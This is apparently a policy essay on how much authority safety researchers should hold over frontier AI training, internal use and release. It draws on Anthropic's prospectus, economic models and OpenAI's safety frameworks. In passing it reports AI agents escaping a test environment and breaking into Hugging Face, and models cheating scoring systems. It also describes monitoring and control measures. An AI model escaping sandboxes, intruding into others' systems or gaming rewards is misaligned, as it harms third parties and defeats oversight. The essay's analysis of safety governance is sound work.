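# Giving scientists and safety researchers more say over frontier AI development

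## Who decides on training and release, and where commercial pressure enters

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. These companies employ safety researchers, technical staff who find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. A model might help someone break into a bank's computers or build a biological weapon, or it might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Safety researchers gather evidence on these dangers, but executives usually decide how to respond, and they are also responsible for bringing in revenue, satisfying investors and keeping up with rivals.

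Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and names who decides. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Proposals to give technical experts more say go further. Some would require managers to listen to the experts, while others would let experts stop a project or choose who runs the company.

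### One model, four decisions

The company first decides whether to start training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text and other data. This produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that would let anyone who stole them run the model. Before training starts, safety researchers know how the previous model behaved, which safeguards failed, and how well the company protects its weights, but they can only guess what the new model will be able to do. Executives know how much computing power the company has booked, when rivals are likely to release, and that the run might fail. Anthropic warned investors that a training run may last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A delay at this stage sets the company back against its rivals more than it wastes money already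 spent. When Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Once training is under way, the company decides, often by default, whether to continue. Pretraining is followed by further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. At this stage, researchers can test unfinished versions. They may see a model cheat the scoring system or try to access computers outside its test environment, while executives see an unfinished product, the money already spent and a schedule that other teams depend on. A company can also pause only part of the work. In 2026, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises without ending all training, as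 The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* recounts.

Internal deployment, in which a company's own staff and systems use a model before or without public release, attracts less attention than release because no customer is involved, but it may matter as much. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so a model that staff may not use cannot help build its successor. By this stage, researchers have test results on the finished model but little experience of how it behaves over weeks of real work, while executives can see how much faster their engineers would go. Waiting slows research, and for a company that expects AI to do ever more of its research, the slowdown grows with each model. Anthropic warned investors in its filing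 that AI-assisted research might carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment when training and internal use begin as well as at release. He also wants a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve the next generation. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the model for security and safety research.

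Release to customers is the last stage. By then, researchers have full test results, reports from colleagues who have used the model, and sometimes the findings of outside assessors. This is more evidence than they had at any earlier point, but it is still incomplete. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic conceded in its filing that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Executives also know which customers are waiting and what rivals have just launched, and the company forgoes sales of a product it has already paid for with each week of delay.

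Between the start of training and release, evidence about a model accumulates, and refusing to go ahead usually becomes harder for the company. Experts who have a say only over release therefore have the best information when management least wants to hear it. They would meet less resistance if they had a say over the start of training, but they would have to argue from the behaviour of older models.

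### Degrees of influence

Experts can have different levels of say over a developer's decisions. The lowest is access to information, meaning the right to see models, test results and plans without a right to be heard about them. Embedded evaluators have at least this much. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some internal models, data and staff. At the next level, the company asks an expert or an advisory body for advice but may ignore it without responding.

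A recommendation carries more weight when the decision-maker must respond to it in writing. The decision-maker can still refuse, but has to give reasons that directors, regulators or a court can read later. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). How much such a group can achieve depends a good deal on whether the chief executive has to explain his decisions to it.

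OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can veto a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But a veto alone does not allow its holder to order a longer test or a safer design.

Control of budget and computing power fills that gap, because whoever holds it decides how many people look for dangers and how many chips they get. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved several dozen technical staff into safety and related work and began moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News. If experts controlled the budget, they could make that choice themselves instead of leaving it to the company, and could keep the staff there when a launch date approached.

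The highest level of control is the power to appoint or dismiss the decision-maker. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Even this power may affect decisions about a particular model only indirectly. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate at Anthropic to defer release decisions to the board.

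This order is rough. A veto is of little use to someone who never sees the test results, and a trust that can replace directors in a few months cannot stop a launch this week. The order also ranks formal authority, the right under rules or contract to make a decision, which can differ from real authority, the effective control over that decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. This is good evidence that a formal power can fail in practice. It is weaker evidence of how a safety objection would fare, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about AI safety.

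### The size of the commercial pressure

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks for investors. OpenAI postponed its own listing to 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one reason, according to Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Software Claude* (2026). The most detailed current figures are therefore Anthropic's, and they may not apply to Google, which has income from other businesses.

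Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Anthropic says this was over twelve times its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. But the analyst Henry Blodget calculated that monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) used this slowdown to explain why investors were nervous before the share sale.

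In its revised prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic tied this revenue to new models. It told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, and that failing to do so could harm the business, Financial Express reported. The October version had already acknowledged the conflict with safety work, saying that protective measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches quoted that passage in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sharply critical of the company. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, and they tend to list too many risks. The passage does show that Anthropic considers the conflict real enough to disclose, but it includes no estimate of what a month's delay would cost.

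Delay is more expensive for Anthropic than for an ordinary software company because its customers mostly pay by use. In the first half of 2026, 83% of its revenue came from consumption rather than regular subscriptions, so a customer who prefers a rival's new model can shift work to it quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks something like this happened that summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he attributes the weaker third quarter largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions seasonal effects, as does Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

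The other feature is debt-like commitments. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Indian Express reports that minimum payments to Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) are due largely whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. An executive who holds back a model therefore also holds back income meant to cover these commitments.

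Competitors are another source of pressure. When Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining, he wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and he called the delay substantial for that reason (reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Amodei had some interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the prospectus, where exaggeration carries legal risk, supports his account of the competition.

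Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the price rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches pointed out, so the rise is weak evidence that the market approved. Public shareholders could not have outvoted management anyway, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Public shareholders influence the company through its share price and its future need for money.

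Commercial interest can also favour caution. A model that attacks a stranger's computer damages its developer's brand, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward responsible companies strongly enough to make rivals copy them. He adds that a leading company has more of this influence than one that lags behind. An executive who believes this can oppose a delay on safety grounds, arguing that if the company loses its lead, less careful companies will set the standard. The argument may be right in a given case, but any developer can make it about any decision, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from a wish to keep the lead for its own sake.

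### What would count as success

Giving experts more say works if it changes decisions for the better. Suppose experts with a veto stop two of ten planned releases, and management would have stopped one of those two anyway. The veto changed one decision. If that model was dangerous, the veto prevented harm. If it was harmless, the company lost income, users lost a useful product, and a less careful rival may have gained ground. More influence for experts is not automatically an improvement, because they make mistakes, have careers and convictions of their own, and were not elected.

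Counting refusals is not enough to measure how much influence a veto gives its holder. An unused veto may be worthless, or it may be so credible that managers never propose anything its holder would refuse.

Outsiders can rarely check even the simpler facts. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the quality of a company's governance is hard to judge because companies have to disclose so little. In the case of the pretraining delay, nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date.

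No one can observe what a company would have done under different rules. When a critic questioned Anthropic's record in October 2026, Amodei listed costly choices the company had made, including the late release of its Mythos model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and said that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the choices were expensive but believes that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. If he is right, safety advice gets credit for some decisions it did not cause. Comparing companies is of limited help because there are so few. Anthropic names only Google and OpenAI as its primary competitors among frontier developers, and the three differ in structure, products and leadership.

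The remaining evidence varies in kind and strength. Economic theory identifies the conditions under which an expert's authority should change a decision, but not whether a given company meets them. Safety frameworks, charters and laws establish who may decide. Case reports are better evidence of who actually decided, but they omit disputes that stayed private. Advisory council records sometimes allow a direct comparison of what experts recommended with what a company then did. Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal data and interview staff, so far largely at the companies' invitation. Surveys, open letters and resignations show what some employees think, but the views of those who kept quiet are uncertain. Spaceflight, aviation, banking and medicine have given technical staff formal powers for decades, and their accidents and investigations are on record. However, engineers and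 doctors understood the dangers in those industries far better than anyone yet understands those of frontier AI.

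## Theory: when an expert's authority changes a decision

A chief executive may make the final decision on a release, but she depends on others to tell her what the AI model can do. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) use an economic model of this dependence to explain why a boss with the formal right to decide often follows the advice of a subordinate who has no such right, and when she stops doing so.

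### The boss who lacks information

In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike at first. Some would be very bad for the boss and some for the subordinate, so neither will choose one without more information. Both can investigate, which takes time and effort. The boss has probability E of learning how every project would turn out, and the subordinate has probability e. Anyone whose investigation fails learns nothing from it.

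If the boss's investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If hers fails and his succeeds, she approves his proposal, which gives him real authority. She might have preferred another project had she known more, but on average his is better for her than doing nothing. If both fail, no project goes ahead.

The subordinate prevails through his own knowledge when the boss is uninformed (probability 1 − E) and the subordinate is informed (probability e), so the probability that he prevails this way is (1 − E) × e. In an invented example, E is 0.4 for an executive and e is 0.6 for a safety researcher. The researcher prevails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of decisions, the executive decides on her own knowledge in 40%, and neither knows enough to act in the remaining 24%.

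An overloaded executive learns less about each decision, so the researcher prevails more often. An executive who follows the tests closely needs him less. His effort changes too, because he investigates in the hope that she will follow him. With a simple formula for the cost of effort, e equals 1 − E, and her knowledge then has a much stronger effect on his influence (all figures invented):

| Chance that the executive is informed | Researcher prevails if his effort stays at 0.6 | Researcher prevails if his effort adjusts |
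|---|---|---|
| 10% (overloaded) | 54% | 81% |
| 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 80% (well informed) | 12% | 4% |

The boss also investigates more, and overrules her subordinate more often, when their aims differ. Let α be the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Her gain from investigating a little more is proportional to 1 − αe. With e at 0.6, that figure is 0.46 when α is 0.9 and 0.88 when α is 0.2, so extra investigation is worth almost twice as much to a boss whose aims differ sharply from her subordinate's. If she expected his proposal to be worse for her than no project at all, she would reject it even when she knew nothing herself. Aghion and Tirole rule out that case by assumption, but a safety researcher who wants to cancel a profitable launch may well face it.

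Opposed interests also discourage people from sharing information. A subordinate may know something that would make his boss's investigation easier. If he tells her, she is more likely to make the decision herself, so when their aims differ enough he does better by keeping quiet. If he has the formal right to decide, he can share the information safely because she cannot use it to overrule him. This is a reason to give experts formal authority even if their judgement is no better than management's. Aghion and Tirole warn, however, that the result may not hold if the subordinate also responds to money.

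Formal authority would directly change few decisions, because it matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. In the invented example, both are informed 24% of the time. If they then agree in three cases out of four, giving the researcher the right to decide changes 6% of decisions. It also raises his effort from 0.6 to 0.7 on the same cost formula, since nobody can overrule him. But by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the boss delegates decisions that matter little to her or on which she trusts the subordinate. The release of a flagship model usually meets neither condition, so executives would be expected to delegate small decisions to safety staff and keep the release decision for themselves.

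Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that nothing happens unless somebody proposes a project. This fits AI companies badly, because a developer with a launch date will release its AI system unless somebody stops it. The product manager is therefore the subordinate making the proposal, and the safety researcher is the person objecting to it. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with less time is more likely to approve a proposal unchecked, so time pressure helps the product manager. If company policy said that no system could ship until the safety staff proposed its release, time pressure would help the safety staff.

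### The executive who knows and releases anyway

Better information does not help if the executive already understands the danger and most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or spend three months improving its safeguards. Waiting would cost it $200 million in profit. It would also cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%, and the accident would do $40 billion of damage. Waiting avoids $600 million in expected harm, which is 1.5% of $40 billion.

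The company would bear only part of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If its share is 10%, waiting saves it $60 million but costs it $200 million, so it releases. Waiting would still be better for society. Suppose users lose $100 million in benefits during the delay. Even if the company's lost profit counts in full as a loss to society, waiting costs $300 million and avoids $600 million of expected harm. In general, the company releases when its cost of delay exceeds its share of the harm multiplied by the expected harm avoided. Here it would wait only if its share were above one third.

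Liability law can raise the company's share of the damage. If courts made it pay for half, it would expect to save $300 million by waiting, so it would wait. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it could raise only $10 billion after the accident, it could pay for at most a quarter of the damage, and it would still release. Aghion and Tirole also note that making owners liable for their subsidiaries' accidents can push them to sell off the dangerous work, which appears to have happened under American environmental law.

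An expert with a veto who weighed all the costs and benefits would stop this release. An expert who considered only the harm would also stop a release when delaying it would prevent $50 million of expected harm but cost users and the company $300 million in lost benefits. That expert ignores those losses, just as the executive ignores harm to outsiders.

A rule that binds every developer reduces the cost of delay for each one. Suppose that $150 million of the $200 million the company loses by waiting is business that would go to rivals. If the rivals have to wait too, delay costs the company only $50 million, less than the $60 million it saves, so it prefers to wait even with its original 10% share. The rule still needs an enforcer, because each company would gain by being the only one to break it, avoiding the $50 million loss and taking customers from the others.

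All of these results depend on the 1.5-point reduction in risk, which nobody can yet measure for a frontier model. If the safeguards cut the risk by only 0.3 points, waiting would avoid $120 million of expected harm, less than the delay would cost society. An executive and a safety researcher with identical values could disagree about the release only because they guess this number differently.

### Rivals who do not wait

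*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much the teams mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

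Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which is one in n cases for n teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of μ / (n × enmity), capped at 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams settle at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 0.2, with an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

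More knowledge about capabilities can make the AI race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When all capabilities are public, a leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead. This is relevant to frontier AI, where the leading companies are a few months apart by Amodei's account.

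Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike and do not discuss a veto, but their model can be used to calculate what happens when one company's experts insist on complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the unrestrained rival now wins two races in three. It has less to gain from cutting corners and more to lose, so it raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. If the rival does not know about the veto, it keeps its safety level at 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls only to about 44%.

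With five teams, the veto lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four race among themselves at a safety level of about 0.25 and the careful company almost never wins. A veto in one firm therefore reduces risk most when the firm has few rivals and they can see that the veto is real. The percentages are a poor guide to real risk, because the model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, developers release many models in succession and can learn from a small accident before a large one.

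Some critics believe that competition eventually makes any internal safeguard ineffective. Frontier training costs more than a company can raise from donors. Investors and suppliers of computing power favour the developer most likely to pay them back, so a company that keeps holding back models loses money and staff, and eventually its place at the frontier. The remaining companies behave like profit-maximisers whatever their charters require, and keep their safety committees only as long as these cost the company little.

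This argument is most convincing when a delay costs more than the company can absorb. But competition takes time to eliminate companies, and with so few frontier developers, one that has a lead or patient owners may keep some freedom for years. The argument is also hard to test, because if a safety committee survives, supporters can say it has not yet become expensive enough to be removed. And competition eliminates careful companies only when their rivals are allowed to be careless. If a rule were enforced on all developers, a company would not lose its place by waiting.

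### Small decisions, complaints and departures

A veto applies to a particular decision, but Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that many accidents grow out of small decisions that nobody would think of vetoing. He described work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary, while everyday variation in the work also shifts its position.

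Backup safeguards hide this drift. When one of several protections lapses, nothing visible happens. How safe a shortcut is also depends on protections that other people may already have dropped. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices about the ship's design, excess cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and timetables. The people who made these choices worked in different departments and organisations, and none could see how all the choices combined. In an AI company the equivalents might be a shortened test, an exemption for an internal tool and a looser reading of a capability threshold. An expert who sees the model only at release would find it hard to object to any one of them.

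Rasmussen doubted two common remedies, wider safety margins and campaigns for a better safety culture. People tend to use up a wider margin by working closer to the boundary of safe operation, and a campaign works only while it lasts. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let staff practise working near it. That advice is hard to follow in frontier AI, where nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. He also expected separate safety departments to merge into ordinary management as laws replaced detailed rules with broad duties. People with safety knowledge would then be present for small decisions, but they would answer to managers with production targets.

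Rasmussen's evidence came largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that drifted without having an accident, so it cannot show how often drift leads to one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This confirms that the pressures he described can cause drift, but not that they caused any particular disaster.

Staff who notice such a drift can complain or leave. Hirschman (1980) called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is mainly about customers and members of organisations. Exit is usually easier for the individual. Voice takes time and effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to let others speak up. Hirschman came to think that this changes when the public interest is at stake, because some people then find taking part rewarding in itself. He suggested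 that customers buy another brand if they dislike a food's taste, but protest if it is a health hazard.

Voice also carries more information than exit. A departure shows at most that somebody was unhappy, while an employee who complains can explain which test failed and why it matters. Hirschman thought this especially valuable when the producer does not yet know how to make the product well, which is true of AI safety. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, voice makes the boss better informed. That can change her decision if she did not know about the danger, but not if she knew and expects others to bear most of the harm, unless the complaint also threatens her own interests.

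The possibility of leaving can supply that threat, particularly for researchers who would be hard to replace. But once they leave, the company no longer hears their complaints from inside. Hirschman also observed that if dissatisfied customers keep switching between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses and none notices the discontent. Safety researchers who move from one developer to another could have just as little effect.

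### The case against expert power

When dangerous releases are rare, most vetoes by experts may be mistakes. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned releases are dangerous, and the experts stop 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about 70% of their vetoes are errors. Giving them a veto may still be worthwhile. If each veto costs society $300 million, the benefits equal the costs when a dangerous release does about $1 billion of damage. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models, so neither the experts nor their critics can show whether the benefits of a veto at a particular company would exceed its costs.

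Experts also have interests. An expert who approves a harmful model will get the blame, while hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when she blocks a harmless one. This makes her too cautious, and the prospect of a bigger team if she finds more dangers may do the same. Company shares and loyalty to colleagues encourage leniency instead. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years in OpenAI's safety teams to argue that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its risks. If he is right, in-house safety researchers may be too lenient, and giving them more power would not correct that.

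When experts disagree, the outcome depends largely on the voting rule. For example, if three experts each wrongly object to 10% of harmless models, independently of one another, giving each of them a veto blocks 27% of harmless models. Requiring two objections blocks only about 3%, but it also lets through more dangerous models. A chief executive who chooses the rule or the experts therefore partly determines the result.

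The objection from democratic legitimacy would apply even if experts never made a mistake. A release decision combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it. Technical training helps with the estimate but gives experts no special right to make the judgement, which affects millions of people who chose neither the experts nor the executives. Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction is probably too high, and that the benefits of a risky action should perhaps be ten times its harms, to allow for errors in the calculation. Other reasonable people would set both figures differently. A model that brought $300 million in benefits and $50 million in expected harm would fail his test, although society would gain from it.

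Defenders of expert power can answer that executives have no public mandate either. That comparison is fair, but owners can dismiss an executive, whereas an expert with a permanent veto might answer to nobody. Defenders can also argue that a veto leaves people where they were, while a release exposes them to a new risk. This argument is weaker when the blocked model would have helped to cure a disease, because patients did not consent to the delay. Saunders wants companies to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, to include people without a financial stake, and to give no power to anyone who cannot be held accountable. He does not ask for rule by experts.

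Limiting the veto would answer part of the objection. A company could restrict vetoes to a few severe dangers, or let each one expire after 60 days unless a board renews it. A mistaken veto would then do less harm, but managers could wait for a justified one to expire, and somebody would still have to decide which dangers are severe enough.

Publishing reasons would let outsiders judge the experts and any executive who overrules them. But some reasons contain trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could use. Having to explain an override also deters executives less when they have more to gain from it. Aghion and Tirole analysed a boss who loses something by reversing a subordinate's decision, and so reverses it only when she would gain more than she loses. By the same logic, an executive would accept the embarrassment of publicly explaining an override only for the most valuable models,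 which may also be the most dangerous.

A right of appeal to a board or an outside panel would let someone else correct an expert's mistake. But the reviewers would know less than either side and would have to rely on whichever they trusted more. Unless they had their own staff and access to the model, the people who briefed them would keep the real authority.

Giving public authorities the decision most fully addresses concerns about legitimacy. An elected legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could leave the technical estimate to experts and bind every developer in the country, though not those abroad. Regulation might also be slow. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, so they came to rely on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. A general duty is quicker to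 adopt, but a regulator needs to know a lot about a model to tell whether its developer has met that duty, and most of that knowledge is inside the company.

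## What company safety frameworks say: who assesses, who recommends, who decides

Most knowledge about a model is held by the company developing it, so experts' formal power starts with the rules the company writes for itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These conditions have an effect only if someone finds that a model meets them and someone acts on that finding.

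### OpenAI: experts recommend, the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and "Critical" when it could make an unprecedented kind possible. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

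The procedure begins with automated tests. Staff choose in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or outside testing. It doesn't have to follow the scores, because it is supposed to weigh all the evidence.

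If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

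OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members and chair, and decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. OpenAI adds that its leaders can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a release by never finishing its review. The chief executive can therefore overrule a member who keeps recommending delay, and then decline to reappoint that member.

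The group does make some final decisions. It approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that management would delegate smaller decisions like these. But a decision that the framework applies still matters, because it starts a process that managers might have preferred to skip.

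OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary, with limits for very sensitive material. The chair settles disputes within the group, but nothing requires OpenAI to record minority views or the chief executive to answer recommendations in writing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise it. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and the company commits to investigating.

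Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023 and quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the group was to send all its reports to management and the board at the same time. Under version 2, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports. The board may still reverse a decision, but it no longer automatically receives the reports it would use to spot one that needs reversing.

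Version 2 also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. An executive who wants to release a system can cite this clause to argue that competition justifies weaker safeguards, but safety staff can dispute whether the conditions are met.

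It is less clear who now brings the evidence together. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Specialists in those teams may notice problems earlier, but a danger that combines two subjects could be left with nobody responsible for it.

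### Safety reviews and safety cases as gates

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of version 2 of OpenAI's framework concerns release, and the model had not been released. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the meantime, it made live monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitors check everything such a model produces, are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and require roughly 20% extra computing power. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents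 hacked startup*.

In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy one.

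A safety case has to explain how test scores support a conclusion. For example, a team claiming that a model in training cannot reach the internet would have to show that the test environment blocks every known route, that attackers (including other AI models) failed to get out, and that monitors would catch an attempt that the barriers missed. A reviewer can then challenge any step. The guidelines follow this pattern, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend repeatedly attacking the test environments to find gaps, keeping records that nobody can alter, and having alerts that automatically pause a run. They cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" while it worked on a framework to codify the practices.

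By November OpenAI was describing three stages: research in closed environments, use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) explains that the middle stage matters because employees may connect a model to the open internet, the company's messages and its code. It also describes a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if the project has no shutdown mechanism of its own. How much power this gives safety staff depends on who may give the instruction.

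Work usually continues by default, but a gate stops it by default, so time pressure helps the safety staff, and the people who want to continue have a reason to supply evidence quickly. This is probably the largest gain in influence that OpenAI's documents offer its safety staff.

The value of requiring a safety case depends on who decides whether it is convincing. If the executive responsible for the schedule decides, the requirement only makes the team write down its reasoning. In its overview of the three stages, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That is looser than version 2, under which the group reviews every covered deployment. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models during training and internal use. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds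 Good Evaluators*, it describes this work as "complementing our safety cases", which does not mean that the organisations approve them.

### Anthropic: a named officer, and a pledge withdrawn

At Anthropic, one executive, the responsible scaling officer, is in charge of carrying out the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, staff tested a model and wrote a report on its capabilities, and other staff could comment. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether it could go ahead. They had to share that decision and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving on. The officer also interpreted the policy and had to ensure the work had enough resources.

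At Anthropic, an officer with a specific duty to the safety policy took part in the decision itself, which OpenAI's advisory group does not do. But the officer was not necessarily independent of the research he was checking. In October 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer. He knew the models well, but he also had strong reason to want the next one built.

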